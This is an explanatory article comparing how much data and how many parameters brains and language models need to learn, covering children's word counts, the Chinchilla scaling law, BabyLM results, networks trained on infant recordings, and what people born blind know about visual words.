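# Sample efficiency and parameter efficiency in brains and neural networks

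## What sample efficiency, parameter efficiency and a capability ceiling are

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Parameter efficiency measures how few adjustable values it needs, which in a brain are roughly the connections between nerve cells. Researchers in machine learning and AI forecasting use both to compare people with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. People are far more sample efficient than these models but apparently less parameter efficient.

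By about the age of twelve, a person has heard perhaps a hundred million words. Companies train the largest language models, often called frontier models, on tens of trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word. The model gets more than a hundred thousand times as much language as the person. But the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections whose strength changes as a person learns, while Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion adjustable numbers. By these figures the brain is about twenty times larger, though Patel's is an outsider's estimate and a synapse is only a rough counterpart to one of the model's numbers.

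### How a language model learns

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all language models use a network design called the transformer. In pretraining, the stage of training that uses most of the text, engineers run the network over web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

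A model's score at predicting the next token is called its loss, and lower is better. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 2. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can know exactly how another person's sentence will continue.

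A pretrained model can keep learning in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to legal questions. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. A user puts instructions or examples into the input, and the model follows them for as long as they remain there. Anyone counting the data a model needs has to specify which kinds of learning the count covers, because a model pretrained on trillions of tokens may pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input. Marginal sample efficiency is how little new data an already trained learner needs to acquire one more skill, and it can differ enormously from sample efficiency measured from the start of training. Patel thinks models have poor marginal sample efficiency too, since AI companies hire at least a hundred experts for each skill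 they want to add, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

### What has to be fixed before the measures mean anything

Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations a learner needs, in training or in use, to reach a stated level of performance. A capability ceiling is the best performance a learner can reach when a named resource (data, parameters or compute) is no longer limited. The resource must be named because the ceiling depends on which one is unlimited. A small network with unlimited text has a different ceiling from an enormous network with one childhood's worth of text.

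*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) finds no standard definition of parameter efficiency and notes that "more efficient" can mean faster, smaller, cheaper or lower in loss, depending on the study. Its remedy is to change one variable at a time and keep the rest of the training set-up fixed.

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) measures both kinds of efficiency by comparing a new design, Thought Gestalt, with the older GPT-2. In the sample efficiency experiment, both networks had about 85 million parameters and were trained on between 12 and 50 million tokens. The ratio was the number of tokens GPT-2 would need to reach Thought Gestalt's loss, divided by the number Thought Gestalt had used. The parameter efficiency experiment kept the data at 50 million tokens and varied the size of the networks. GPT-2 would need about 30 million parameters to match Thought Gestalt at 21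 million, a ratio of roughly 1.4. The two ratios come from separate experiments, and neither can be calculated from the other.

The comparison also depends on the chosen level of performance. The choice hardly mattered in that experiment, because loss fell with data at nearly the same rate for both designs (the fitted exponents were 0.152 and 0.149). When two learners improve at different rates, the ratio between the amounts of data they need changes with the target, so a figure like "a thousand times more sample-efficient" applies only at a particular level of performance.

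The task matters at least as much. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even GPT-2, tiny by current standards, appears to beat people at predicting the next token while falling far short of them on practical tests. Someone who measures prediction will therefore conclude that networks passed human level years ago on modest amounts of text, which is very different from what they would conclude by measuring competence at a job. Even language learning has no single sample efficiency. In *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's language input, more data still visibly improved grammar at that small scale but did much less for meaning and knowledge of the world.

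Prior knowledge is whatever a learner has before its first example of a task, whether from evolution, earlier life or pretraining. People disagree about how to count it when they compare humans with neural networks, and driving is the usual example. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while companies have used far more driving data than that to train self-driving cars. Samuel Knoche, in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, replies that the teenager is being fine-tuned after roughly two decades of pretraining. Patel counts sixteen of those years and still puts the gap at a factor of one thousand to ten thousand.

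Larger networks generally lower their loss more for each token they process, as Gwern stresses, so a developer can improve sample efficiency by making the network larger. If a comparison between a person and a model ignores size, it omits a resource that may explain either one's sample efficiency.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known attempt to put size and data into one equation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with a scaling law, a formula that gives loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

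L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, because even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, because the network has taken a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks. With α at 0.34, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the size penalty.

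In these terms, a ceiling on performance is a floor on loss. If data is unlimited, the last term vanishes, and the loss of a network of size N can get no lower than E + A/N^α. If size is unlimited but data is not, the loss can get no lower than E + B/D^β. These are limits on how well a particular kind of network can predict text, and they don't translate directly into limits on what such a network can do, let alone limits on brains.

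Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula so they could work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. They concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. It is more parameter-efficient than Gopher because it reached a higher score with a quarter of the parameters. Gopher's smaller dataset doesn't make it more sample-efficient, because it never reached Chinchilla's score.

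Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget; developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it smaller and train it for longer. People are at the opposite extreme from these smaller models, hearing roughly one word for every million synapses. This isn't a flaw in the brain, because the rule assumes that computation is scarce and text is plentiful, and the reverse is true for a child.

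The constants have a history of their own, which matters because people still argue from the old ones.

| Constant | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The refit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They had noticed that the published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the Chinchilla model and the results of the original team's other two methods. They didn't have the raw data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the same formula again. Their version gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The original team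 had averaged its errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error, raising the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula with the 2024 constants gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.08 comes from limited size and just under 0.08 from limited data. The unrounded 2022 constants give 1.92, with 0.09 from size and 0.14 from data. The totals nearly agree, but the loss from limited data is almost twice as large with the 2022 constants. The 2024 constants are also inexact. The standard error on B is 1293, more than half the estimate.

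*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice on splitting a compute budget holds despite these problems. The form of the equation is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples the effects of N and D instead of adding them, as the Chinchilla formula does, and the new law predicts held-out runs better in most of its tests. On the farthest extrapolations, the error fell from 9.82 to 1.57 for one set of runs, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 for another. The difference may be small for budgeting within the tested range, but it could be large when the formula is used to predict how a network of brain-like size would perform with as much text as a child gets.

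### Where the dispute stands

Most of the arguments in the current debate appeared soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how many times a fact had to occur in the training text before GPT-3 learned it. If once or twice was enough, he questioned whether the model was a slow learner. One reply was that GPT-3 had needed over a thousand times more text than a person reads in a lifetime, but could then take on a new text task from very little further data. Kokotajlo answered that people also learn from years of sight and sound, and that the human brain, which is roughly a thousand times the size of GPT-3, might owe its remaining advantage to size.

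In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain proves that a much more powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, including training. Byrnes also expects its discovery to set off a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it within weeks or months. The hardware guess rests mainly on Byrnes's view of what computations the brain performs, and only partly on how little data people need.

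Three pieces in 2026 then addressed the efficiency gap directly. On 8 June, Patel argued that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in sample efficiency, and that making present models larger cannot close the gap with people. Gwern, in an essay begun in 2024 and finished in June 2026, also asked why the networks are so small for what they can do. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and the disparity is far greater if each synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, as many people interpret the neuroscience. Yet Gwern doubts that GPT-3 knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, and finds a thousandth more plausible, in which case brains seem to use their capacity inefficiently. Gwern speculates that brains are heavily over-parameterized networks, far larger than their data would seem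 to require, and that training such a network intensively on a small, varied data set makes it generalize well. Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and expects that closing the rest will require more compute, which makes it less likely that a single graphics card will be enough.

These positions are hard to compare because each combines answers to several questions. How large is each gap when people and machines face the same task with comparable prior knowledge? Does one gap explain the other, so that people learn from little data because their brains are so big? And would a machine that learned from as little data as a person also reach a higher ceiling, or only reach the same one sooner?

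## How many words people hear, and what networks learn from as many

Published estimates of how much more language a model gets than a person range from a thousand to a million times. Some of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much people hear, but more of it arises because writers choose different models and people of different ages.

### Counting a person's words

Nobody has recorded everything a person hears between birth and adulthood, so every lifetime total is an extrapolation. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates an upper and a lower bound. In talkative surroundings, the people around a child say about a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, adds roughly 10 million words a year, so someone who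 has read that much since childhood may have reached 400 million words by twenty.

Where adults talk much less around children, a child hears closer to 100,000 words a month. Without reading, that adds up to about 6 million words by age five and 30 million by twenty. Frank points out that such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. The lower bound is therefore a better guide than the average to how much language a person needs, since a child surrounded by constant talk may hear many times that amount.

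A Princeton project has directly measured how many words children hear in their early years. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, in most homes for more than two and a half years. Software then identified and transcribed the minutes when someone was talking in the same room as the infant. A companion paper, *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), gives totals of 6 to 27 million words per child for the eight children whose recordings the team has fully processed. These totals fall within the 3 to 32 million words that Frank's bounds imply for the same period.

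The individual words in these transcripts are unreliable. The software's error rate against a human transcriber was 51 percent, although two human transcribers differed almost as much (49 percent). The total word counts are more reliable, because the software's counts correlated with the human ones at 0.84. The totals are probably too low, since the microphones missed whatever the child heard away from the main rooms of the home.

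Researchers most often quote a figure of 100 million words by the age of 13, or about 21,000 a day. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, take it from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who used daylong recordings of young children. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates 200 million by adulthood, based on 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. At that rate, a person would need about 15 hours a day for 18 years to reach the total. That intake is slightly below Frank's upper rate for speech alone, so Patel's figure is high for a person who reads little and too low for a keen reader. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, use an older estimate of 350 million by college age, which is near the top of Frank's range.

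### The ratio to current models

The amount of text that networks train on is harder to determine, because many AI companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. For today's frontier models, Patel gives only a range, from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Case | Words the person has met | Tokens the model has read | Ratio |
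|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 million (keen reader aged 20) | 15 trillion | about 40,000 |
| Middle | 100 million (typical 13-year-old) | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| High | 30 million (20-year-old who heard little and did not read) | 100 trillion | about 3 million |

Counting each token as a word inflates these ratios by perhaps a third, which is small compared with the roughly ninetyfold difference between the low and high cases.

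Ratios near a thousand mostly come from older models. In 2023, Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, and the bottom of that range compares GPT-3, trained on about 500 billion tokens, with the best-read adults. Llama 3 was trained on thirty times as much text as GPT-3 four years later, while the amount of language people hear stayed the same. Patel's ratio of "close to a million" is at the high end. A model would need 200 trillion training tokens to reach a million times Patel's own figure for humans, and 10 trillion would give a ratio of 50,000.

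At least one published ratio is inconsistent with the usual word counts. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, writes that models train on over a trillion words, a thousand times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. That implies the 13-year-old has encountered about a billion words, or about 14,000 in every waking hour, which is faster than people talk. With the usual estimate of 100 million words, the ratio is about ten thousand.

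Age also matters because abilities differ. A frontier corpus has millions of times as many words as the 6 million a five-year-old has taken in, but the model trained on it can review a contract, which a five-year-old can't do. All of these figures compare only how much each learner has taken in. The cleanest way to compare what they learned is to train a network on as many words as a person gets and test what it can do.

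### Networks on a human budget

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from about as many words as people hear growing up. Entrants train a model on either 10 million or 100 million words, drawn from a mixture of speech to children and other text, and the organisers give every entry the same set of language tests. Because the number of words is fixed, better scores have to come from the network's design, the training method or the choice of text.

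The 2023 winners used a refined version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. According to the organisers, it outscored models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, which *Baby Scale* describes as a single transformer trained on both kinds of prediction. The organisers also found that 2024 entries using more computation in training tended to score higher. A network can go over the same 100 million words dozens of times, so training on a small amount of text can still take a lot of computation. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

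Many of the 2023 entrants tried curriculum learning, in which the network gets simple text first and harder text later. This resembles how adults speak to babies, in short, simple sentences, whereas the usual pretraining program, as Fyshe notes, is as likely to start with a technical manual as with a page for children. Curriculum learning mostly failed, with a few modest improvements. One possible reason is that a designer fixes the order of the texts, whereas children choose much of their own experience, according to Rowland, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*. They crawl towards a new toy, for example, or point at something that interests them.

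Networks also learn words in a different order from children. In parents' reports, babies' first words include "mommy" and "hi", whereas Fyshe lists "on", "you" and "his" among the first that language models learn. The models start with the most frequent words in their text, which in English are grammatical words with little meaning of their own. Two learners with similar test scores may therefore have learned in quite different ways.

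### Grammar

Networks trained on small amounts of text learn grammar best. The standard test, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. When Warstadt and colleagues built the test in 2020, people as a group agreed with 96.4 percent of its answers.

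Renduchintala and Bhatia trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text, and it scored 74.8 percent. The same network scored 80.1 percent when trained on 10 billion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2 percent. Compared with the GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens, it had about 560 times the parameters and 150,000 times the text, but it scored less than ten points higher and still well below people.

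The averages include some very bad results. On nine of BLiMP's 67 tests, the small network did worse than guessing, which means it systematically preferred the wrong sentence. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the network was unable to learn these constructions or had just seen too few examples. For each of the nine, they replaced 1 percent of the training text with ordinary-looking documents that another language model had written to include the construction. That came to about 3,000 relevant sentences in 100 million tokens. Eight of the nine scores rose. Their paper also gives Llama 3's results on four of the tests.

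| Test | Small network, web text only | Small network, 1% targeted text | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" or "herself" moved to the front of a sentence | 37.2 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Position of "only" in sentences with "ever" | 20.9 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Questions formed out of a clause that is itself a subject | 40.4 | 52.2 | 49.9 |
| Quantifiers with "there is" | 23.4 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

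The top row covers pairs like "It's herself that Anna admires" and "It's herself that admires Anna", where only the first is grammatical. The small network beat Llama 3 by 29 points on these pairs, and reached 72.3 percent with as few as 30 example sentences. More web text did not help on its own: the network trained on 10 billion tokens scored 36.2 percent.

The small network was given examples of the exact construction being tested, and Llama 3 got no such help, so the comparison doesn't show that the small network is a better learner. The examples also came from a model with 120 billion parameters that was trained on far more text than any person has read. And the network went over its training text 20 times, so 30 sentences meant 600 exposures.

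Some of the smaller gains may be partly noise. As a control, Renduchintala and Bhatia added synthetic text that did not target any construction, and one score fell by nearly 11 points. Targeted text had raised the score on questions out of subject clauses by about the same amount. The remaining test, also about reflexive pronouns, stayed below chance however much targeted text they added.

The experiment does show that the amount of text is a poor measure of what a network has had the chance to learn. A construction may be so rare on the web that a network learns it poorly from trillions of tokens, even though a few dozen clear examples might be enough. If children hear many such examples, some of the human advantage comes from the data, not from a better learning algorithm. Nobody has yet counted how often children hear these constructions.

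Networks trained on small amounts of text also resemble people in how they treat very common phrases. People seem to store phrases such as "pick up" as single units instead of assembling them each time. Houghton and colleagues trained three networks on the 150 million tokens of the latest BabyLM corpus, less than half of what they estimate a college-age person has met. They then built a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from a network's internal activity. The more common the phrase, the less strongly the classifier identified its "up" as the ordinary preposition, both in all three networks and in a much larger model trained on web text. Storing whole phrases therefore doesn't seem to require more language than people get. Houghton and colleagues urge caution in comparing a network's tokens with a person's words, since people meet language in a rich context and a text model receives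 only the text.

### World knowledge and reasoning

The networks in *Baby Scale* were weakest at world knowledge. They learned from transcripts of videos that 20 families had recorded from their children's point of view. GPT-2 scored 55 percent on a grammar test with a child's vocabulary when trained on one family's transcripts, on average 142,000 tokens, and 67 percent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of everyday knowledge, in which the model had to tell plausible situations from implausible ones, its score stayed at 50 percent, the same as guessing. Its score also barely changed on a test of whether it could apply a category's properties to its members, ending at 50.5 percent.

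A child in a talkative home hears more than those 2.8 million tokens in four months, so the result doesn't set a limit on what a network could learn from 100 million words. The same researchers also trained networks on up to 200 million words of conversation between children and adults, generated by GPT-4. Scores for meaning and world knowledge rose faster on this material. Real talk at home may be a poor source of facts for a learner that has nothing else, because people seldom mention what everyone in the room can see. But GPT-4's conversations, like the targeted sentences in the grammar experiment, contain some of what a model trained on much more text had learned.

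The largest difference is in reasoning about unfamiliar tasks. Frank wrote in 2023 that a model trained on human amounts of text produces incoherent continuations at best and shows no in-context learning, while even a child who has heard very little language can learn a new game from an explanation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of support, mostly with things to look at or handle, whereas AI researchers test models on complex problems in text alone. Frank wants children and models to be given matched tests but expects a gap to remain, because adults pass most of the tests designed for models after encountering only a small fraction of the language that models are trained on.

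### Eight children and eight networks

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reports that infants learn language far more efficiently than chatbots. The article summarises interviews from *MIT Technology Review* and presents no new experiment. Frank told the magazine that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, and that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator".

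*The Richness of Experience*, the year's most detailed research on the question, used the Princeton recordings to train a separate network for each of the eight children. Each network started with random parameters and received only the speech from that child's home, in the order the child heard it. One part of the network learned to divide the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another part, a transformer, learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

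The network for a child referred to as Coral developed units that matched 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English, and it learned thousands of words. Coral's parents filled in a standard vocabulary checklist every month, and the network's progress on the 649 words from that list closely followed Coral's own. Across all eight children, the networks reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the child on average. The study appeared in *Science* in November, according to the Russian news report *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

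Part of this agreement comes from the method. For each child, the researchers adjusted how fast the network learned, how often it updated its parameters and how much old speech it went over again, so they could make it learn faster or slower to match the child. They collected reports of what the children understood only up to the age of 16 months and extended the curves from there. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean artificial speech generated from the transcripts, which removed one of the harder problems a baby has to solve.

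The experiments that varied the amount of input are more useful for judging sample efficiency. Coral's recordings came to about 10 million tokens a year. With 70 percent of each day's speech, the network learned roughly nine-tenths as many checklist words as with all of it. With 30 percent it learned 80 of the 649, and with 10 percent it learned none by the age of two. A tenth of Coral's input is about a million words a year, close to Frank's lower bound, and children who hear that little do learn to talk. On this evidence, the network needs far more speech than a child does to start learning words, even though the two seem to do about equally well in a talkative home.

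Repetition was just as important. After one pass through each day's speech, the network had learned almost nothing, and it needed 25 to 30 passes to keep up with Coral. The researchers compare this repetition to the way the brain is thought to replay the day's events during sleep. If brains replay experience on anything like that scale, children process many more words than they hear. That would narrow the gap in training between children and networks, but children would still need only the words they originally heard.

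The word "learned" also means different things for the children and the network. The parents reported which words their child understood, while the network only had to predict how a word would sound. Because it received only speech, it could not connect the word "cup" with a cup.

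## What blind and deafblind learners show about sensory data

Word counts leave out most of the data that reaches a child's brain. A two-year-old who has heard ten million words has also spent thousands of hours looking at faces, cups and staircases, while a model trained only on text gets no visual data. Some researchers therefore argue that a child gets at least as much data as a language model, most of it through the eyes. People born blind provide a test of this argument because they grow up without that visual data.

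### LeCun's estimate

The best-known calculation comes from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies it out term by term. On the model's side are 10 trillion tokens, which at 2 bytes each fill about 20 trillion bytes. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. On the child's side, LeCun multiplies the waking time of the first four years by the capacity of the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain:

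16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

That is a little over 50 times as much data as the text. LeCun concludes that text carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works from it.

LeCun's more recent figures for text and vision are much closer together. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each. His estimate for the child is a tenth of his earlier one, as it would be if each fibre carried one byte per second instead of ten.

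Measurements support the lower rate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the electrical pulses of the ganglion cells, each of which sends one fibre into the optic nerve. They repeated each film many times to separate the pulses that depended on the picture from random variation. The seven types of cell they studied sent between 6 and 13 bits per second on average. Across the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 fibres, that came to 875,000 bits per second, or just under 9 bits per fibre. LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, is about nine times as high.

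The human figure is an extrapolation that assumes each of the roughly one million fibres from a human eye carries as much information as one from a guinea pig's. Koch and colleagues also treated the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat each other's signals, so the true total is probably lower.

Knoche used their rate to redo LeCun's sum for a 12-year-old. Because both eyes see mostly the same scene, Knoche counted the second eye as adding only a fifth to the information from the first:

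1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

This is about 300 terabytes. Knoche compares it with 40 trillion tokens, the upper end of what developers of open models have disclosed. At 16 bits of storage per token, the child's visual input is about four times the text. But text is partly predictable, so a token carries less information than the space it takes up. At Knoche's estimate of 4 bits per token, the visual input is 15 times the text. (The Chinchilla model's loss of about 1.97 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, so 4 is a reasonable round figure.)

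By this estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered roughly ten times as much information as a frontier text corpus contains. LeCun's original rates would make it 170 times as much. If the corpus has 100 trillion tokens, the ratio falls to between 1.5 and 6. Frontier models now also train on pictures and video, and Byrnes points out in a reply to Knoche that a fair comparison with sighted people would have to count those too.

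### Why raw bits overstate what a child can learn

Counting the bits at a later stage of vision completely changes the comparison. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives bit rates for several stages. The table multiplies these rates by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares the totals with 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each.

| Where the bits are counted | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text |
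|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's original rate | 160 million | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, scaled from Koch and colleagues | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times as much |
| Optic nerves, from *The restless brain* | 1 million | 2 × 10^14 | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10^12 | one-eightieth |
| Conscious awareness | 100 at most | 2 × 10^10 | one eight-thousandth |

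Nobody knows which of these stages corresponds to a language model's tokens, and the choice changes the ratio by a factor of more than a million.

Even a correct bit count would be of little use for understanding learning, because most visual input repeats what came just before. When someone looks at a screen, the eyes send millions of bits per second, but each second's input is nearly the same as the last. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern calls the raw sensory bitrate meaningless for this reason. According to Gwern, attempts to measure the information in images, video or sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and small networks learn these kinds of data easily. In programs that generate images from text, the part that processes the text is often far larger than the part that generates the image.

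LeCun agrees that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting one part of its input from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. A film in which every pixel changed at random would have the highest possible bitrate, but a network could learn nothing from it. More repetition doesn't necessarily keep helping, though. A child may learn how things fall from the first hundred falling cups, and the ten-thousandth adds hardly anything even though it delivers as many bits as the first.

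Some of the input that isn't repetitive is also useless, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. According to The Next Web, networks that try to predict each pixel of a video produce a blurry average because the video contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun's method, JEPA, instead predicts an abstract description of the scene and ignores the rest. By LeCun's own account, then, a good learner should throw away much of the data that makes the child's total so large.

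Estimates of visual data in tokens vary even more than the bit counts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood. A calculation in the online discussion *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gives about 32,000 trillion tokens for a 30-year-old, more than thirty thousand times the top of Patel's range. A critic in that discussion objected that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve.

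Even Patel's lower figure for sensory data would greatly narrow the gap between what a model gets and what a person gets. If a person gets 100 billion sensory tokens and a model gets 100 trillion tokens of text, the model gets a thousand times as much data, compared with close to a million times as much if we count only the person's words. So Patel can't dismiss sensory data just by saying there isn't much of it.

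### The argument from blindness

Patel and Byrnes both reply that people can do without most of this data. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the data that the senses send to the brain is visual.
2. People born blind get little or none of that visual data.
3. Their general competence is comparable to that of sighted people.
4. Therefore the volume of visual data does not explain human competence.

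The visual share of sensory data is uncertain. Byrnes puts it at more than 99 percent, but from memory, and adds that people disagree about how to count. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together double the total, which would make vision only half of it. The optic nerves have many fibres, but fibres differ in how much data they carry. Koch and colleagues mention that hearing fibres in frogs sometimes use about 90 percent of their capacity, compared with about 30 percent for the optic fibres they measured.

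The conclusion is much weaker if vision supplies only half of sensory data. If sensory data followed the Chinchilla formula with its 2024 constants, losing 99 percent of it would multiply the penalty for limited data by more than five, while losing half would raise the penalty by less than a third. Learning well would therefore be remarkable only after the larger loss.

Whether blind participants have had any visual data depends on how researchers choose them. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) set strict conditions in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*. Of their 25 blind participants, 16 had never perceived light and nine had minimal light perception. All were blind because of damage to the eyes or optic nerves, not to the brain. Other studies accept people who saw for a few years. For example, the 17 "early blind" people in *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex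 of the blind* include one who lost their remaining sight at ten.

### What people born blind know about the visible world

The premise about competence is the hardest to test. Most research has focused more narrowly on what blind people know about things that only sight can reveal, which should be especially difficult for them. John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. In the 1930s, an educational psychologist called blind people's use of visual words "verbalisms", believing that the words had no meaning for them.

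Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman challenged this view in 1985 with observations of a blind four-year-old called Kelli. As Bedny and colleagues recount, Kelli held out her hands when someone told her to look. When someone asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colours but she could not. Landau and Gleitman also asked a woman blind from birth to define twenty verbs connected with sight. To explain "notice", the woman said a person could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

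To get a measure they could compare across people, Bedny and colleagues asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The list covered most of the common English verbs for seeing and for giving off light, along with verbs of touch, sound and movement. Each participant judged 2,041 pairs, which took six to eight hours spread over several weeks. The list also included made-up verbs, such as "to carrot", to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention.

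Another 266 sighted people rated the pairs online, to show how much sighted people differ among themselves. For visual verbs, the judgments of the blind and sighted groups were indistinguishable. If blindness changed the meaning of these verbs, the blind group's ratings should have been further from the online ratings than the other sighted group's were. Both groups distinguished "peek" from "stare" by how long and intense the look is, and "blaze" from "glow" by the strength of the light. On verbs of touch and sound, the blind participants agreed with each other more than the sighted participants did.

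Ratings like these show how words relate to each other, which is only part of what people know. Knowledge of particular animals is a harder test, because few people ever touch an animal such as a rhinoceros. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 55 sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The table gives correlations between their sortings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column measures how consistently sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles.

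| Property | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed well on the animals' shape and texture but poorly on their colour. Sighted participants sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as pink or black-and-white, but the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern.

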